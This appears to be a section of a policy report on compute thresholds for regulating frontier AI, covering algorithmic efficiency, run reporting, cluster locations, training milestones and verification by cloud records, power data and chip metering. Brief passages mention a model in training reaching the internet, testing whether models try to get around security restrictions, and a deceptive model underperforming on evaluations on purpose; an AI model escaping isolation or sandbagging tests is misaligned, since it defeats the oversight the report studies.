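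*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives an estimate at the high end. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability, and finds that this falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A reader commenting on the copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that most of the effect comes from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

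The objection is fair if the catch-up rate is meant to measure technical progress in general, but it may still be the right rate for a regulator to use. If a model trained wastefully turns out to be dangerous, the public needs to know how soon someone else could build an equally capable one cheaply, and the first developer's waste shortens that time.

Some researchers think new algorithms contribute fairly little. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at a factor of about 1.6 a year if the data and model size stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale.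 According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The researchers then extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 operations to 10^23, 100,000 times as many.

If they are right, small developers gain less from better algorithms than large ones do, and capable models will fall below a compute threshold more slowly than the headline rates imply. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for an ability that now requires 10^26 operations to require only 10^25.

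| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to go from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 operations | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a threshold meant to mark a constant level of ability would be badly out of date within a few years unless lawmakers updated it.

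### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability with little compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions in a competition mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If so, the compute total reported to a regulator would rise by less than 10%.

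DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case because it started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding a fifth to DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations gives about 4 × 10^24, still less than half the EU threshold.

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They recommended leaving it out of the compute total, partly because the scaling laws described pre-training alone. They also expected that post-training wouldn't let a model skip several generations of growth. A year later, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Companies had also begun to shift their budgets toward post-training. Epoch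 AI's running list of findings, *AI software progress*, records that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Some of the gain from reasoning models comes from inference compute, since these models are trained to think for longer before answering each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. But companies expanded inference compute and reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the trend can't show how much each contributed.

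*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which extra inference cuts the training compute needed for an ability a hundredfold, from 10^26 operations in a model that answers at once to 10^24 in one that tries many times or reasons for longer. The developer or user would pay for the extra inference every time the model ran, which would limit how widely the ability could be used, but the cost might not be much of an obstacle to a cyberattack on a single valuable target.

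Tools such as code execution and web search also improve a model's performance without adding training compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 improved significantly when it had access to tools. A compute total for the model alone doesn't account for the abilities that tools add to the product.

### Distilled and specialised models

The clearest measurement of distillation in Epoch AI's 2025 article is for DistilBERT, an early "student" model that kept 97% of the performance of its larger "teacher", BERT, with 3% of the training compute. BERT was a small model that predates today's chatbots, so it would be risky to assume the same ratio for a frontier model. If it did hold, a company could distill a 10^26-operation teacher into a student trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold.

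Distillation is now routine. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth. The EU's counting rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so a student's total is a particularly poor guide to its ability. But a regulator that had examined the teacher would have a good idea of what the student might be able to do, provided it knew the two were related. Asking which models supplied a student's training data might therefore be more useful than getting a more exact total.

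A compute threshold designed for chatbots misses specialised models such as biological design tools. These tools, which include models that predict the structure of proteins, need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences to address this.

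Hooker is unimpressed with the separate compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological data just below half of the training set, because the model would then be subject to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Heim and Koessler weren't sure the separate threshold made sense either. Researchers have little evidence on how biological models improve with compute, and data quality matters more for them. A threshold low enough to cover these models may also cover many university laboratories.

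### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much these effects had separated capability from compute at the frontier. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish partly answered this question in a post on X, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, that some used much less, and that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

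McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. As AI systems take on more of the research into algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs stay the same size. According to Globaïa's summary, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

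According to Transformer's 2024 article, the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If McCandlish is right, that claim now has exceptions, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss some models that a regulator would very much want to examine.

The statement gives no totals for individual models and doesn't name the ones below 10^26. "Most" refers to the number of releases, so a company that released six modest models and two enormous ones could truthfully make the same claim. The total for a model below 10^26 might be 9 × 10^25 or a small fraction of that, and the difference matters a lot to anyone choosing a new threshold.

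McCandlish also did not explain how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, reports a later clarification that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, the compute used to produce synthetic data, or any contribution from larger teacher models.

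In the same thread, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that the models below the figure were probably several versions of Opus, a smaller line, and that one of these might have learned partly from Mythos. If so, the 10^26 figure still identifies Anthropic's strongest models, but it misses the next strongest, which also advanced the frontier when they came out.

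Nesov's own estimates also show how little outsiders knew. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is at least three times too high if those models are indeed below 10^26. McCandlish likewise said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion, that the news was bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model takes less compute than the designers of such agreements assumed, a secret project needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26, which is a large and expensive training run.

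### Lower thresholds

According to IT之家, Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left one serious incident, involving Hugging Face, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. Outsiders cannot check that belief without the other companies' compute totals.

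A lower threshold catches more of the capable models, but also more harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 81 models above 10^26 operations and 165 above 10^25, with the numbers rising faster each year. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore roughly double a regulator's caseload. If outsiders overestimate training compute, as McCandlish says, both forecasts may be too high.

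Many organisations can afford a 10^25-operation run, which costs about $7 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. Heim and Koessler also cite research showing that the computation available per dollar doubles roughly every two years. Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, which avoids placing heavy duties on all these organisations but also exempts a small company that builds something dangerous.

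Lowering the threshold once helps only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut to the threshold makes up for about two years of progress. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same cut makes up for one year.

A compute threshold may not need to keep falling. Heim and Koessler point out that there would be reason to raise it if regulators found that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or if society learned to defend itself against what those models can do. They treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall.

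### Moving thresholds

Lawmakers could instead write a rule with a threshold that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler mention the possibility of setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. The threshold would then rise as larger models are trained, without new legislation.

A threshold that rises with the compute used for the largest models would move in the wrong direction if the aim is to catch a fixed level of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that this compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues for two years while algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the threshold will be 25 times higher and each operation will achieve 9 times as much. A model just below the threshold would then be equivalent to one trained today with 225 times as much compute as the current threshold allows. Such a rule makes sense only if the danger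 comes from a model being ahead of all others, for instance because defenders have had no time to prepare.

Hooker prefers a percentile threshold, under which regulators would examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines several measures of risk, with separate rankings for different kinds of model. The European Union defines its poverty line similarly, as 60% of median income, so that it rises with wages. A percentile makes the regulator's workload predictable and ensures that regulators always examine some current models.

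But the share of models that are dangerous may not stay at 5–10%. In the invented example, a regulator that examined only the top 10 models out of 100 would catch all ten dangerous ones only if its ranking were perfect. A developer would also struggle to know in advance whether it was covered, because that would depend on what its competitors released the same year, and the rule would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive. Calculating either kind of moving threshold also requires the compute totals of the leading models, which most developers keep secret.

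### Tests based on the company

A regulator could instead look at the size of the company, measured by revenue or research spending. Epoch AI suggests organisation-level regulation to avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count. If the rules cover the whole company, it doesn't matter whether a new model's ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or a teacher model. A company also can't escape the rules by dividing the work among several models that each fall below the threshold.

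A revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory with no product, even though it might be training some of the most advanced models in the world. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover big pharmaceutical and car companies, which spend billions on research. The rule would therefore have to specify spending on AI, and lawyers would argue over what that includes, just as they do over training compute.

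Neither test provides information about an individual model. Transformer argues that even spending on a particular model is less closely related to its performance than training compute is, and a company-wide figure is even less closely related. Both tests would miss a small firm that distils a powerful open-weight model. Company size therefore works best for deciding which companies should have safety procedures and answer a regulator's questions. The regulator still needs a way to choose which of a company's models to test first, and compute is one of the cheaper ways.

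### Compute combined with capability tests

The remaining option is to add test results. Heim and Koessler's scheme uses a compute threshold to select models for testing, which reduces the burden on developers whose models exceed the threshold but prove harmless. The EU already allows something similar, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. But models below the threshold go untested, so this approach does not catch the dangerous ones among them.

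To catch capable models below a compute threshold, a rule has to cover any model that either exceeds the threshold or performs well enough on a test. Some versions of California's SB 1047 tried this by including models whose capabilities were similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls the approach "a bit of a fudge" that may be necessary. It is awkward because a developer has to test a model below the threshold to learn whether the law's testing requirement applies.

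A cheap, standard test would reduce that problem. In the invented example, every developer could run a short set of public benchmarks on its models. If the benchmarks flagged two of the four remaining dangerous models below the high compute threshold, along with five harmless ones, the regulator would examine 22 models and find 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. With the lower compute threshold, it had to examine 45 to find 9. A real benchmark might do much worse, especially since Heim and Koessler warn that a company, or even a deceptive model, could underperform on purpose.

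Test results also arrive too late for duties that begin before training, such as security during the run. Compute and company size are among the few things anyone can know in time.

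## What duration, cluster location and run milestones add

A compute total shows how much computation goes into training a model, but not when or where the company runs it, or how much is left. A regulator also needs those facts if it wants to visit a data centre, test a half-trained model or ask for better security before the weights exist. They should be easy for the developer to report, because its engineers already have a schedule and know which machines they use.

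### How long a run lasts

The length of a run alone is a poor guide to its size. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days and 100,000 of the same chips running for 9 days both use 900,000 chip-days, so at equal utilisation they perform the same amount of computation. On Nvidia H100s at 35% utilisation, that is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's. DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training would take eight weeks on 2,000 chips and less than six days on 20,000.

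A regulator that knows how long a training run has lasted, and the number, top speed and utilisation of its chips, can calculate the total compute with the hardware formula. Without the utilisation, it can still calculate an upper limit, because no chip exceeds its top speed. Suppose a developer has been training for ten days on a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second and reports 4 × 10^25 operations so far. At top speed the cluster could have done 8.6 × 10^25, so the report is possible. It implies a utilisation of 46%, near the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical. If the developer had reported 9 × 10^25, the regulator would know that something was wrong without checking any logs.

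A training run's calendar time can be longer than its running time. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a model in training had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A pause like that makes a run eleven days longer without adding any computation. A regulator that asks only for the start and end dates will overestimate either the size of the run or the time the chips spent idle, so it should also ask for the hours of actual training.

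The length of a run also determines how much time outsiders have to act. Testers could examine a checkpoint every month of a 90-day run and compare the results, but they could hardly arrange one visit during a 9-day run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) envisages independent tests throughout training. It assumes that the most capable systems take months to train and that only a few companies attempt such runs, once or twice a year. Larger clusters weaken the assumption that training takes months.

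### How soon a large cluster crosses a threshold

A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, the figure in Executive Order 14110, performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second at 35% utilisation. At that rate, it reaches 10^26 operations in about 33 days and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over three days.

| Cluster's top speed (FLOP per second) | Number of H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation | Time to 10^26 at 35% | Time to 10^26 at 50% |
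|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 33 days | 331 days | 231 days |
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days | 23 days |
| 5 × 10^20 | 506,000 | 16 hours | 6.6 days | 4.6 days |

The chip counts assume 16-bit arithmetic. The same chips have twice the theoretical peak speed in an 8-bit format, so a developer that reports a cluster's speed has to name the format. Otherwise, a regulator could think the cluster is twice its actual size.

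These times affect how often companies need to report. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions and 7 days to answer any follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

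If quarterly reports covered only the past, a company could start a 33-day run the day after one report and finish it 58 days before the next. The Bureau's six-month outlook avoids this for runs already planned, but works less well when plans change. The time allowed for answering questions is also long compared with the run. A company that received its first questions on the day training began, and took the full 30 days and then the full 7 to answer, would send its last answers four days after the run ended.

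The Bureau asked for comments on whether quarterly notice was timely enough. For a cluster of this size, quarterly notice is probably good enough for counting runs and booking testers, but too slow for anything meant to affect a run in progress. Monthly reports would help a little, but a cluster five times as fast could still start and finish a run between two of them. It makes more sense to tie reports to events, with one notice due a fixed number of days before a large run starts and another whenever the date or expected size changes by more than a set amount. The EU's two-week notification deadline also runs from an event rather than a calendar date.

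### What an address tells a regulator

The address of a training cluster determines which country's inspectors can enter it. Inspectors can also use it to identify whom to contact for access, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a firm that only owns the building. On site, they can check things that paperwork can't establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors look for chip tampering and compare what they find with the site's filed usage reports.

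Physical security also depends on the site. A paper from the research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. When it appeared, no company met SL3, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee. A regulator can read a company's security policy without knowing where its cluster is, but needs the address to find out who holds keys to the server room.

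Regulators can check a cluster's reported size against the site's power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 101,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If a developer reports training on a cluster that large at a site with a 30-megawatt connection, either the chip count or the address is wrong. The local grid operator will know the size of the connection, and the planning authority may too.

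Regulators can't tell from a data center's address which model a company is training there. The same chips can train a model in March, run small experiments in April and answer customers' questions in May, while the building looks the same from outside. A cloud company's building may also serve dozens of customers at once. Even within one developer's site, the exact cluster can matter more than the building. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter, *AI*, that Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, so an inspector who checked the wrong cluster would learn little about how well the company protects those models.

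### Several sites and rented chips

One run can also use several sites. The machines at each site train on part of the data and regularly exchange updates to the model. Links between cities are slower than links inside a building, so chip utilisation may fall, but it is still one run with one compute total.

A regulator that collects only site-by-site reports can easily miss a training run split across several sites. For example, three sites that each have a top speed of 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second are all below 10^20, but together, at 35% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in about four weeks. A regulator can match the developer's report on the run to the site reports only if the developer lists every site and each site's report names the runs it contributes to. If the sites belong to different cloud companies, no single provider has the whole record.

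A developer in one country can rent chips from a cloud company based in a second country, in a building in a third. The first country's government can question the developer, the second's can question the cloud company, and the third's can inspect the building. The US tried to use its authority over cloud companies in Executive Order 14110, which required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this requirement as a working precedent for "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Such rules could require a provider to find out who really owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for.

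Identity checks don't measure how much computing a customer does. The same paper describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for measuring it. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 35% utilisation, reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 80 million H100-hours, so a provider might set its first warning at 40 million. But the provider may not know the utilisation. A customer that achieved 50% would reach 10^26 after 56 million hours, so a warning at 80 million would come well after it had crossed the threshold.

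The location of the chips also matters for export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and enforcing the rules depends on knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has moved through a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide no way to find out either. A reported address may be out of date if nobody has checked it recently.

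### Before training starts

Knowing a run's planned start date gives a regulator the most options, because no weights exist yet. The regulator can ask how the company will protect the weights, which dangerous abilities the company expects, and when it will test for them. The regulator can also reserve its own testers. If the company's answers are poor, it can still fix the problem without discarding a partly finished run.

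*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that this notice should gradually become more demanding. At first a company would only tell the government about the planned run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe). Eventually a regulator might have to approve some runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. The paper argues that the extra burden would be small because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. That is plausible for notice and a risk assessment, but if approval were required, a slow regulator could leave a cluster worth billions of dollars waiting.

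In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security wasn't good enough by January.

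Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator who asks for a delay at this stage is therefore asking a company to give up something valuable, even though training has not started. Planned start dates also need updating, because a testing team booked around the original November date would have had nothing to test.

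### From the actual start to the end of pre-training

The regulator can use the actual start date to forecast when the run will end. If a 10^26-operation run begins on 1 March on the example cluster, pre-training should finish around 3 April. If the company is still training in May, the regulator has a reason to ask whether the run has grown, paused or gone badly. The regulator can also check the start date against outside records, since chip-hours and electricity use should rise at about the same time.

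While the run continues, a regulator with the legal power can still ask the company to pause, test a checkpoint or restrict who can copy the weights, but it is too late to ask for precautions that had to be in place on the first day. By the end of pre-training, the company has a finished base model that a thief could copy, and it can calculate the total compute used instead of forecasting it. The regulator can compare that total with the estimate in the first notice and find out whether reinforcement learning will push the model over a legal threshold.

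The start of reinforcement learning should have its own date, because the model may then gain abilities that the base model didn't have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face. OpenAI had already shown that a developer can stop at this point. According to 日本時事新聞, it announced in August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest model intended for release, and said it was holding back its largest planned training run.

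### Why a run may have no clear end

Pre-training has an end date because the developer plans how much text to train the model on and stops at that amount. Post-training often has no planned end, and several versions of the model may be in use while the next is in training. If a law requires a report "when training ends", one company might send it after pre-training and another six months later, and both could defend their choice.

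A regulator can avoid the problem by asking about events that leave a dated record, such as when anyone outside the training team first uses the model, when the company creates the exact version it submits for testing, and when the cumulative total passes a stated figure. The regulator also needs a rule for later changes to the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment both during development and after deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its reports on a model if post-training changes what it can do or if new connections to other software increase the risk. OpenAI has also committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

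A rule based on changed capability is better targeted than one based on extra compute because, as the previous section described, small amounts of reinforcement learning can produce large gains. But only the company can tell whether capability has changed, and only if it runs the tests. The six-month review can catch changes that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting, though six months is a long time for a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

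### First internal use

Until recently, governments usually learned about a new model when the company announced it. By then, the company's employees may have been using it for months. This internal use matters most when the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

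In the research stage, the model runs in isolated systems, and OpenAI relies mainly on that isolation and on monitoring. In the internal stage, employees use the model for their real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Because OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation, it tests before internal use whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

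External deployment brings many more users, some of whom will deliberately try to misuse the model. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outside experts. It also reviews the warnings from its monitoring during internal use, so evidence from the internal stage affects the release decision. A regulator that first hears about a model at release will have missed the period when that evidence accumulated.

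The company runs these reviews itself and decides whether a model passes. But each review should have a date and a result, so it would be easy to report. If the law required companies to report them, a regulator would learn when a model was about to leave isolation and could ask for the test results first.

Some models are dangerous enough to need safeguards even if the company never plans to release them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at this level for the first time in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a company kept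 such a model for internal use, a regulator that waited for a release date would have no opportunity to check the safeguards around it.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Internal use also matters because employees of AI companies do AI research. If a new model makes them much faster, the next model arrives sooner and may speed up the one after that. In the full version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors without human guidance.

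*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. One would limit the speed of this process by making a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two other principles would also attach legal requirements to internal milestones. As Parekh summarises them, companies would have to assess risks every time a frontier model starts training or enters internal use, and government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases.

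Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times reads the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure. That seems right, because a company that waited 90 days could lose its whole lead over its American rivals if they didn't wait too. This is an argument for putting the wait into law.

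The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Claude models would need six more generations to reach an extremely dangerous level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months and give regulators much more time. Both figures overstate the delay if companies can do other useful research while they wait. Amodei in effect replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

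A wait of any length depends on milestones that a regulator would have to determine. The wait starts when training ends, which is hard to date if post-training continues. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether engineers may use an unfinished checkpoint for research before the 14 days begin. A law would also have to define a "much stronger" model and distinguish capability research from safety research, which often use the same code and staff. A compute total helps with none of this, so the regulator would need the dates of the first internal use and the first use in capability research, and some access to records of what employees asked the model to do.

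### Release

By the time a company is ready to release a model, the regulator can have test results for the finished product with its safeguards on. It can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, or refuse permission if the law allows it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls this last option a release gate.

A regulator's options after a model's release depend on how the company releases it. If customers use the model through an API, the company can still add safeguards, limit access or withdraw it. Once a company publishes the weights, however, nobody can recall the copies people have made, so the regulator has to act before release.

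A release date is the easiest milestone to verify because it is public. For earlier dates, the regulator has to take the company's word unless someone else's records confirm it. Companies have the same problem with each other. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI development and said there would have to be a credible way to show that the leading companies had actually slowed, Scientific American reported.

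### What cloud records can confirm

Cloud providers hold the best outside records. To bill customers and run their machines, they already log chip type, chip-hours, the network connections between machines and the power the machines draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 possible checks by readiness and counts these records among the few that regulators could use now.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 rented H100s over 33 days, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. The provider's bill shows the same chips in use for 45 days. If they did only 10^26 operations, utilisation was 26%, which is rather low. An inspector who had only the bill, and assumed 30–50% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, would estimate 1.2 to 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The developer might have a good explanation, such as a failed first attempt or twelve days of safety tests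 on the same machines. The inspector can't confirm this from the bill alone, but can ask the developer how the chips were used for the extra twelve days.

Billing records can closely confirm a run's dates and chip-hours, but only roughly confirm its total compute. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a developer that trains in its own data centre has no independent bill.

Software can also guess what kind of work a cluster is doing. Training has a distinctive pattern of steady power use and heavy traffic between machines. Researchers have trained classifiers on records of these signals, including a public dataset from an MIT computing cluster. The classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. The 95% figure also comes from settings in which nobody was trying to fool the classifiers,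 and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

Even at 95% accuracy, most of the classifier's flags may be wrong if training runs are rare. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would find 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 other jobs. Only 28% of the flags would be correct. That is fine if a flag leads to a phone call, but much too inaccurate if it leads to a raid or cuts off a customer's service. False alarms matter less for a run that the developer has already declared, because the regulator only wants to know whether the job on that cluster looks like training, though the classifier still can't identify the model.

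### Chip sales, power and satellite images

A regulator can use sales records to estimate the most computing a company could have done with its own hardware. A company that has bought 50,000 H100s needs about 67 days to reach 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation. If it declares a run of that size that took 30 days, it must have rented more chips or bought them elsewhere, and the regulator can ask where. Because very few firms make advanced AI chips, a regulator could collect these records from a handful of sellers. But the records show only who bought the chips, and the buyer may rent them out, resell them or store them until its data centre has power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, later backed by records of each change of owner and random audits.

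Electricity meters show whether the chips are busy. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The example cluster's chips alone would use more than 400 times as much. A sustained load of 70 megawatts is easy to detect, and if it begins in the week of the declared start, it supports the developer's account.

A power meter can't distinguish AI training from other work that keeps large clusters busy, such as climate modelling, molecular simulation, financial calculations and serving chatbot users. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often power-based methods misclassify other work as training. Until one does, a regulator can use power data to question a declaration but shouldn't base a penalty on it.

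Satellite images are most useful for finding undeclared sites. Infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat. Analysts can also estimate how much power a site could use by counting cooling units and examining electrical equipment in ordinary photographs. A site that can draw 100 megawatts could hold roughly 86,000 to 114,000 H100s running at full power, assuming 60–80% of the power reaches the chips. The estimate would be wrong for newer chips, which each use more power and do more computation per watt. It also doesn't show what the site is actually doing.

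Photographs have one advantage over a bill or a meter reading, because they show a site during construction, long before training starts. A regulator that sees a very large data centre being built, and has no declaration for it, has time to ask who will use it.

These records can make gaps in a company's declarations more visible, but they can't prove that it has declared all its runs. If a company declares one 33-day run and its chips were busy all year, it might have used them for the other eleven months to serve customers, run experiments or train another large model. Finding out which requires an audit of how the whole company uses its chips.

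### Checks built into the chips

A chip could in principle keep its own record. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against someone who wants to change the numbers.

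Researchers have proposed two stronger designs. One scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and it needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in and out. A single sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

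Neither design exists as a working prototype. By one estimate in the same paper, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this kind of metering, and another 4 years to get it into enough chips. If they started at the end of 2026, a regulator could start relying on it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

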